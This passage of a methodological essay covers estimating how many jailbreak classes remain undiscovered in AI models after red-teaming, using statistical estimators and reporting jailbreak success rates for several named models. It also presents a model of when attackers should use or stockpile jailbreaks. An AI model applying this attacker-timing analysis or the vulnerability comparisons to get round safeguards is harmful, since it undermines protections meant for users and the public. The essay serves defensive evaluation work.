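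Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, kept the attack techniques fixed and changed only who combined them. FAR.AI's toolkit has 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 that experts built. They called an attack universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains.

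| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | n/a |

The experts were far more productive, but they mostly exploited the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. In this case, skill mainly changed how quickly weak points were discovered. GPT-Red's extra skill also changed which tasks it could solve, and a forecast would need to correct for the two effects differently.

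The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are also specific to the toolkit. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which are often stronger but take more resources. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The two groups may have defined "universal" differently, but an analyst who saw only FAR.AI's 1,500 failures could easily have concluded that such jailbreaks were too rare to worry about.

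Anthropic's bounty programme had a similar limitation. Participants sent 569,000 queries to its two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak that met the company's stricter standard. By the approximation for zero finds, this result rules out rates above about one per 190,000 queries at the 5% level, but only for people like those participants. Anthropic reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. More queries from the same participants would have lowered the limit without making it apply to the experts.

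Tools also change how many attempts fit into an hour of testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK institute using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused their requests. The institute's red team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Six hours of automated prompting could involve more attempts than a person would make by hand in months.

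### The gap between attacker and target

If skill matters this much, a forecast needs to predict how it will change. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) related attack success to the difference in general capability between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairs of AI models with four automated attacks that imitate human red-teamers. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

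They defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The typical relationship across targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where the success rate is the share of harmful requests that the best of the attacks could break. When attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%.

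To forecast human red-teaming, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8%. The formula gives a success rate of 64% against a target that scores 80%, 30% against one that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. Human testers would therefore find fewer jailbreaks as models became more capable, even if the testers worked just as hard and the developer patched nothing.

The same formula predicts that a released model becomes easier to break as attackers get better tools. Against a target that scores 90%, an attacker that scores 80% succeeds 10% of the time, while one that scores 95% succeeds 62% of the time. A count of the remaining classes above a floor rate would rise too. In the earlier example with ten finds, 14 unfound classes had rates above one find per 10,000 hours. If better tools made testers ten times as fast at finding every class, the number above the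 same floor would be 25, even though the system had not changed.

General capability only roughly predicts how strong an attacker or target is. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to safety training. They also warned that a model specially trained to attack might attack better than its test scores predict. GPT-Red is probably an example, since it started as GPT-5.5 and improved mainly through practice at attacking. The forecast for human attackers also assumes that the automated attacks represent what people can do, whereas people carry what they learn from one harmful request to the next.

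### Jailbreaks that attackers save for later

A record of discoveries contains only what people chose to reveal or use. An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model that could do more for them. The July 2026 post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of this choice.

Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months. It might stop working because the developer improves its filters, because somebody else finds and reports it, or because it fails on newer models. Suppose also that misusing a model today is worth one unit, and that the value grows by one unit each time capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

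U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak survives, and the second is its value if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the best wait is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The post takes τ = 4.3 months from METR, which tracks how quickly the length of tasks AI models can complete is growing. With a half-life of 6 months, the best wait is 6/0.693 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months. At first, waiting raises the jailbreak's value by 23% a month, while its chance of survival falls at a rate of about 12% a month. As the value grows, the same monthly increase becomes a smaller percentage of it, until the two rates are equal.

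| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 times |

The last row uses an estimate, cited in the post, of how long secret software flaws typically survive before someone discloses them. This case is extreme because it assumes that value keeps growing in the same way for almost seven years. At a half-life of 6 months, waiting gains the attacker only about 22%, so even a modest need for quick results could outweigh that gain.

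Withholding jailbreaks would distort a discovery curve most just after a release. If ten attackers each had a jailbreak with a half-life of six months and followed the formula, the developer would see no use of these jailbreaks for more than four months. Then about six of the ten would appear together. A model fitted to the quiet months would not predict this burst, because the record would contain no sign of it.

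The argument assumes that the attacker plans ahead, uses the jailbreak at a single chosen time and risks nothing by waiting except that the jailbreak may stop working. It also assumes that value grows by the same amount with each doubling, although growth could level off or accelerate. Finally, it assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering new attacks, which the post acknowledges may be false for some models. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no data on how many. The post also suggests that capable people who see little use for today's models may start looking for jailbreaks when models improve, which would increase search effort after testing has ended.

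The half-life is the easiest part of the model to check. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many jailbreaks from the catalogue of 0DIN, a bounty programme, worked on three successive Anthropic models, with 130 working on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before it finished testing. If every jailbreak that worked on a newer model had also worked on the previous one, about 70% of those that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and at least 12% of those still worked on Fable 5.

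Both percentages probably understate how long a secret jailbreak lasts, because developers can train against jailbreaks that researchers have disclosed. But other people can still discover a secret jailbreak on their own. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, and Wallace and colleagues note that another research group discovered it at about the same time.

Bounty participants have less reason to wait, because they are paid for reporting jailbreaks and someone else may report the same one first. They might still hold back a jailbreak if they expected rewards to rise, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A developer that announces a higher reward in advance could therefore cause a lull in reports followed by a burst.

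### Fixes that do not carry over to the next release

The target changes as well as the attackers. Franco tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using an adaptive search and a simpler attack that tried one persuasive framing of each request. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five AI judges found the answer harmful.

| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
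|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search, when the model answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive attempt, when the model answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The combined attack success rate was half as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, but for Fable 5.1, a minor update, it was higher than for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did better than Fable 5.1 partly because it gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only attempts that got an answer, the difference between the two models became much smaller under adaptive search but remained large under persuasion.

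Franco also changed the attacker between rounds, using a newer model against Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both kinds of attack, but the newer model might be especially good at writing persuasive prompts. Still, a better attacker would not explain why adaptive search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco considers the direction of the overall change better supported than its size. The tests also left out production filters and monitoring, which would stop some of these attacks.

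FAR.AI compared two Grok versions with a toolkit that doesn't adapt to the target, which avoids the problem of a changing attacker. Using expert-guided attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.

Regressions like these make it hard to fit a geometric model across releases. In the earlier example, ten fixes reduced the discovery rate from 0.1 to 0.0107 an hour. If an update then tripled the rate, as one tripled Franco's combined success rate, it would undo the equivalent of about five fixes. Continuing the old log would mix data from two different systems, but starting a new one would discard the finds that still apply. A developer that updates its model every few months may never collect even ten finds on a single version.

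### Forecasting the same testers on the same system

A geometric model can still forecast what the same testers will find if they keep working the same way on the same system. This forecast is legitimate under Littlewood and colleagues' view that a security figure describes a system together with its attackers, and it is often the one a manager needs. If a team expects six more classes in its next 1,000 hours, the developer can compare the cost of those hours with the cost of hiring new people or buying a different automated attacker.

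Such a forecast is more informative when it is high. If the forecast of six more classes is right, at least six classes remain, and other attackers with similar skills could find them. If the forecast is close to zero, the team may just have run out of its own ideas, as GPT-5.5 did on the tasks that GPT-Red later solved.

The forecast is also useful only over a short period. Ten testers who each work 150 hours a month complete 1,000 hours in about 20 days, and their skills, their tools and the system might stay the same for that long. They would need almost seven months to complete 10,000 hours. At METR's rate, their AI tools would double in capability at least once in that time, and the developer would probably have replaced the model.

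## Estimates that assume less, and how to check them

A geometric forecast assumes that the rates of classes nobody has seen keep falling by the same factor. Other methods replace that assumption with extra data, which can be the number of times testers find the same class, the overlap between two teams' finds, or a separate estimate of how many classes the system had at the start.

### Classes seen only once

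If nearly all of the testers' successes on a frozen target are repeats of known classes, the next one will probably be a repeat too. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number for the missing mass, the probability that the next successful attack belongs to a class not yet seen:

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on a collaboration with Alan Turing on wartime code breaking, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

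To see why it works, suppose we set aside one of the n successes at random. The probability that its class is absent from the other n − 1 is f₁/n, because this happens only if testers saw that class exactly once. If the order of the successes carries no information, we can treat the one set aside as the last one found. So f₁/n equals, on average, the missing mass after n − 1 successes, which is slightly more than the missing mass after n.

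The invented log of 12 successes in 40 hours gives three different answers, depending on the counting rule.

| Counting rule | Classes found | Seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wording | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| By method | 5 | 1 | 8% |
| By fix | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Dividing f₁ by the hours instead of the successes gives the current discovery rate, here one new method per 40 hours. This works for any pattern of class rates, so the analyst doesn't need to know which model is right. In the earlier comparison of tails, testers at hour 10,333 would have seen about 28 classes exactly once under the power law and 4.5 under the geometric model. The estimated rates are then one new class per 370 hours and one per 2,300 hours, both close to the true rates. However, the estimate doesn't show how quickly the rate will fall.

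Good–Turing fails if the developer patches each class at its first appearance. Every class then appears once, so f₁ equals n and the estimate is 100%, however few classes remain. Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* points out that the Boeing engineers' immediate fixes caused the same problem. A developer can avoid this by patching the public system while testers keep attacking an unpatched copy.

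The copy has to be the same model, not one retrained from the same recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that such models have different weaknesses. In one of the paper's audits, human annotators confirmed only 58% to 60% of the responses that an automatic judge had called vulnerable. Such errors could badly distort f₁. Suppose a judge reports 100 successes, of which 60 are real and include six classes seen once. The real successes alone give an estimated missing mass of 10%. If each of the 40 false ones looks like a new class, the estimate rises to 46%.

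Small logs also provide very weak guarantees. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a result from McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any set of class rates. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error in the Good–Turing estimate is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 25 successes and 95% confidence, this limit is 1.05, which guarantees nothing because the missing mass must lie between 0 and 1. Lowering the limit to ten percentage points would take about 2,600 successes. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but a developer with 25 successes can't rule out large ones without further assumptions.

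### The chance that a user meets something new

In a July 2026 paper, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to a software release. They estimate what fraction of users would meet a defect that testing missed, rather than how many defects remain. They argue that a count can be a poor guide to whether software is ready, because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

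They treat each beta-test report as a random draw from the user population, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next user meets an unseen defect. They call this estimate a conservative upper bound because it attributes every defect seen once to the unseen pool, although some are common defects that happened to appear only once.

This bound holds on average, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In one simulation, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas created 20 defects, each accounting for 5% of encounters, and drew 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of samples. The average margin of 1.6 percentage points is small compared with the estimate's random error, which has a standard deviation of about 15 points.

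With 100 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 89% of samples. All 20 defects had appeared in the same proportion of samples, leaving nothing to miss. A single missed defect would account for 5% of encounters, so the estimate would cover it only if at least five other defects had appeared exactly once, and on average only 0.6 had. In this test, the estimate therefore failed as an upper bound in almost every sample where a defect remained.

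The method also needs a record of how many users encountered each defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that public bug archives don't provide this, because people usually file a defect once, however many users encounter it. A jailbreak bounty that pays only the first reporter would miss repeat discoveries in the same way.

All the reports must also concern the same version of the software, because fixing a defect can expose others behind it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore present the estimate as a snapshot, to be recalculated as new reports arrive.

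The fraction depends on who is searching, so a red team's log can be used to estimate the chance that the same team's next success will be new. Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they test a system on a different mix of inputs from the one it will receive in use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust a confidence bound for that difference. Applying their method to jailbreaks would require knowing how often real attackers try each kind of attack.

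### A lower bound on the number of classes

Like the discovery rate, the missing mass doesn't determine how many classes remain. Anne Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the number by also using f₂, the number of classes seen exactly twice:

unseen classes ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

If a class's appearances follow a Poisson distribution with mean x, the chances of seeing it zero, one or two times are e^(−x), x e^(−x) and x² e^(−x)/2. The square of the second chance is twice the product of the other two. If every class has the same x, the expected number of unseen classes is exactly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ stand for their expected values. When x differs between classes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number unseen can only be larger than this. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* gives the proof.

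Chao's lower bound can be far below the true number. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, three of them seen once and two seen twice. The paper models the remaining 21% of the probability as 21 unseen answers with a 1% chance each. Good–Turing estimates this missing mass as 3/15, or 20%, which is very close. Chao's formula gives 9/4, or about two unseen answers, although there are 21.

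In the earlier example with ten finds, the Chao bound for a frozen target would be about 4.5 classes under the geometric model and about 10 under the power law, even though both models have infinitely many classes. The bound also applies to expected values, so the estimate from a single log can exceed the true number by chance.

A related method, the Good–Toulmin estimator, forecasts how many new classes further testing will find. If future testing will be t times as long as past testing, the forecast is

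t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

Vipulanandan and colleagues report that the estimator performs well up to t = 1, where the additional testing equals the testing already done, but can become unstable beyond that. In a log as small as the invented one, it can fail even at t = 1. Counting by method, the forecast for another 40 hours is 1 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −1 new classes. For another 80 hours, it is −14.

Researchers can reduce this instability by giving less weight to the later terms, though this smoothing adds no information to the log. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems and diseases language models know. They extrapolated to 100 times as many answers as they had collected, and some of their results contradict each other. They estimated that Mistral-7B knew 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 human diseases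 of all kinds, even though the first group is part of the second.

### Overlap between two teams

Capture–recapture takes its name from ecologists who mark captured animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate faults from the overlap between independent inspectors. For red-teaming, two teams attack the same frozen system without sharing what they find. If they find n₁ and n₂ classes, with m in common, the estimated total is

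N = n₁n₂/m

The second team found a fraction m/n₁ of the first team's classes. If it found the same fraction of all classes, the total is n₂ divided by that fraction.

Suppose a system has 20 classes and two teams test it. Each team has a 0.8 chance of finding each of ten easy classes and a 0.1 chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each team finds 8 easy classes and 1 hard one, and the expected overlap is 10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.1², or 6.5. The estimated total is therefore 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5. Together the teams have found 9 + 9 − 6.5, or 11.5, different classes, so about one seems to be left. The actual average is 20 − 11.5, or 8.5, and nearly all of those classes are hard.

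The table keeps 20 classes and nine finds per team, and changes only which classes each team finds easy.

| Which classes are easy | Expected overlap | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten for both teams | 6.5 | 12.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| All equally easy (0.45 each) | 4.05 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| A different ten for each team | 1.6 | 51 | 34 | 3.6 |

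Teams with similar training and tools will tend to fall in the first row. Telling the second team to avoid the first team's methods would push the result towards the last row. The formula works when the classes one team finds easy are no easier than average for the other. That condition is difficult to arrange if some jailbreaks are hard for anyone to think of.

Adding teams can partly correct an estimate that is too low. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains how Chao's method grew out of capture–recapture. A version for T separate samples multiplies f₁²/(2f₂) by (T − 1)/T, where f₁ is the number of classes that exactly one team found and f₂ is the number that exactly two teams found. For the two teams in the first row, it again gives about one remaining class, but as a lower bound instead of a best estimate. With five such teams, the expected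 counts give a lower bound of 3.6 unseen classes, while the true number is 5.9.

Chance also affects the estimate. With nine finds each, an overlap of five would give an estimated total of 16, and an overlap of eight would give 10. Both overlaps are within about one standard deviation of the expected overlap in the first row.

### A worst case for the remaining rate

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, avoid estimating individual rates by asking which rate would be worst. Suppose a jailbreak class has a discovery rate r and the developer fixes it as soon as testers find it. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−rt). If it survives, it contributes r to the remaining discovery rate, so its expected contribution is

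r e^(−rt)

A class with a high r has probably gone, and one with a low r contributes little even if it remains. The greatest contribution lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

e^(−rt)(1 − rt) = 0

so r = 1/t, and the largest possible contribution is 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718. If the system started with N classes, including those since fixed, their combined expected rate is at most

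N/(et)

In the geometric example, 24 classes started with rates above one find per 10,000 hours. After 333 hours, the bound on their combined rate is 24/(2.718 × 333), or one find per 38 hours. The geometric model predicts one find per 93 hours for the whole system, so the bound is about two and a half times the predicted rate. The bound falls in proportion to 1/t, which allows long forecasts without fitting a curve to the finds.

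The bound doesn't require discoveries to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are related. If testers always found five particular classes together, each would still have the same chance of remaining after t hours, and the average remaining rate would be unchanged. The actual rate would vary more, because the five classes would either all remain or all be gone. If one fix closed several classes early, the average would be lower, so the bound would still hold.

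This bound requires each class to keep the same rate until somebody finds it. A discovery that makes related classes easier to find breaks this condition. Bishop and Bloomfield examine the similar case of a fault that a bad repair introduces at time c. The fault's contribution is at most 1/(e(t − c)), because only testing after time c counts. The same formula applies to a jailbreak class that becomes easier when someone invents a new technique. If that happens at hour 300, the limit on the class's contribution at hour 333 is about ten times as high as for a class whose rate never changed.

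Bishop and Bloomfield also consider software that people use in different ways at different times. Testing one kind of use doesn't provide evidence about another, so the bound applies only once testing has covered all of them. A red team that has spent all its hours on role-play can't count them as testing of ciphers. Poor repairs also raise the bound, to Nd/(et) if each fault causes d failures before engineers fix it.

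Their field checks mostly support the bound over long periods. They applied it to three experimental programs containing 31 distinct faults in total. Most times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty correction. For a telephone switching system, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. The bound is most pessimistic when rates are widely spread. For rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high.

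The weak point for red-teaming is N, the total number of faults, because there is no established way to estimate it for jailbreak classes. Software engineers can estimate N before release from the size of a program. Bishop and Bloomfield used the known number of faults for their experiment, and for the field data they assumed 50% more faults than had been found. If the 17 mechanisms in the MLCommons benchmark were a complete list of jailbreak classes, the bound after 10,000 hours would be one find per 1,600 hours. With the 5,688 tactic clusters in *WildTeaming at Scale*, it would be one per five hours.

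Counting repeats on a frozen target can at least show that a guess for N is too low. The chance that a class appears exactly once is rt e^(−rt), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, so the expected number of classes seen once is at most 0.37N. If testers have seen 20 classes exactly once each, a value of N much below 54 would be hard to defend.

### Searches that change their own odds

Good–Turing, Chao's bound and the worst-case bound all assume that the chance of finding each class stays the same during testing. Research on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs, shows what happens when that chance changes. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs the same way throughout, while a greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and makes variations of them. Each discovery therefore changes what the greybox fuzzer tries next, much as a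 red-teamer builds on a partial success.

Estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in a greybox campaign, because the probability of discovering a specific error increases during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this underestimation adaptive bias. An engineer who relied on these estimators might need to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

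Suppose testers have seen two classes once each in 1,000 hours, which gives an estimated discovery rate of one new class per 500 hours. If both appeared in the last 50 hours, after the testers learned a new technique, the current rate may be closer to one per 25 hours, because the earlier testing was done without that technique.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that adaptive bias can also make estimates too high. To reduce it, they divided a campaign into short stretches in which the search had changed little. They shuffled the records within each stretch, estimated the rate at which the fuzzer was reaching new code, and extended the trend. For four of five programs, the error was at least ten times lower than with a standard method from ecology. An automated red-teamer could produce enough data for this approach, but ten finds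 from human red-teamers are too few to divide.

A separate error arises when several new classes appear together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which four pieces of code have been seen exactly once after 99 runs. The Good–Turing estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The next run enters a long, rarely used section, and the number seen once jumps to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

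Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03. In blackbox tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was about one-fifth of Good–Turing's. A jailbreak that combines six new tactics presents the same problem, and an analyst could count it as one successful attack instead of six discoveries.

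Lee and Böhme's correction helped less when the fuzzer adapted. The improved estimator was still too high by more than a factor of ten on average, and another existing method was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program. A red team using such estimates needs a way to check whether its own are too high or too low.

One proposed stopping rule for greybox fuzzing is to wait until the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that adaptive bias is then small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this. The rule would be unreliable for jailbreaks with the class rates used earlier. In the geometric model, the expected number of classes seen once stays at about twice the expected number seen twice, and under the power law with exponent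 2 it stays at about four times. The two counts would become equal only by chance, which could easily happen in a small log.

### Checks for a red-team programme

All these methods need a better log than most programmes publish. Anthropic had to reconstruct the hours in its first bounty from queries and a survey. A developer can avoid this by recording every session as it happens, including those that find nothing. The log should also include every repeated success, the tester responsible, the date of each patch, and whether testers had seen other people's finds. People should check a sample of the successes so that the judge's mistakes aren't counted as new classes.

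With this log, an analyst can test a forecast before relying on it by fitting the model to the first part of the campaign and comparing its forecast with what happened next. In the geometric example, the first five finds take 82 hours. An equal-faults model that matches the first and fifth rates estimates 6.8 classes in total, so it predicts fewer than two more finds. The geometric model predicts five more in the next 250 hours, which matches the invented log. Forecasts can therefore distinguish between models that fit the complete log almost equally well.

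Real logs would rarely give such a clear result. With five finds and a best estimate of k = 0.8, the approximate 95% interval for k runs from 0.43 to 1.5. An analyst should therefore repeat the comparison as more finds arrive and keep the failed forecasts in the record. If the finds keep exceeding the forecasts, the model is probably failing to account for a heavy tail or for attackers getting better.

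Passing this test shows only that a model can predict the same testers' results, but a fresh team can provide evidence about what other people would find. The developer can first have the new team attack the frozen copy, without any information about earlier finds, and use the overlap between the two teams' finds for capture–recapture. The new team can then attack the patched system. After ten fixes, the geometric model predicts about one new class in the next 100 hours. If the fresh team found five in that time, a result with less than a 1% chance under the forecast, the developer should discard the forecast even if it had worked well for the original team.

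Planting known weaknesses can show whether testers have become better or worse at finding them. The developer reopens some old jailbreak classes on an isolated test copy and doesn't tell the testers which ones. Suppose the testers find eight of ten planted classes in the first month. In the sixth month, they spend the same number of hours but find only two of another ten, chosen to be equally hard. Their search has become much less effective, so a fall in new finds over those months would be weak evidence that the safeguards had improved.

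A developer can also use planted classes to estimate the total number of real ones. If testers find nine real classes and eight of the ten planted ones, the estimate is 9 × 10/8, or about 11. But if the planted classes were as easy as the easy ones in the capture–recapture example, the true number could be 20. Planting five easy and five hard classes would give about the right answer on average, but to choose that mixture the developer would have to know how hard the undiscovered classes were. Attanayake and colleagues plan a more complete version for fuzzing, in which they will generate artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code and test whether the estimators recover the right total.

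A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak has no repeats to count. Fuzzing researchers have the same problem when they find no bugs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to apply Good–Turing to the code that inputs reach instead. The chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, provided that any new bug would involve new code. A red team could similarly count classes of partial jailbreak. The result would limit the chance of finding a universal jailbreak only if any universal jailbreak had to come from a class of partial jailbreak that testers had not yet seen. That condition might fail, because a universal jailbreak could be a stronger version of a known class.

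Finally, developers should report every estimate under several class definitions, since the invented log's missing mass ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the definition. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When the same recordings were divided into 14, 44 and then 78 kinds of activity, the share of activity with too few examples rose each time. If new jailbreak methods keep appearing while the number of fixes needed stays the same, the repairs are probably broad enough to cover the new methods, but if both keep rising, they probably aren't. Developers should choose the definitions before testing begins, because afterwards it is easy to prefer the one that makes the curve look flat.
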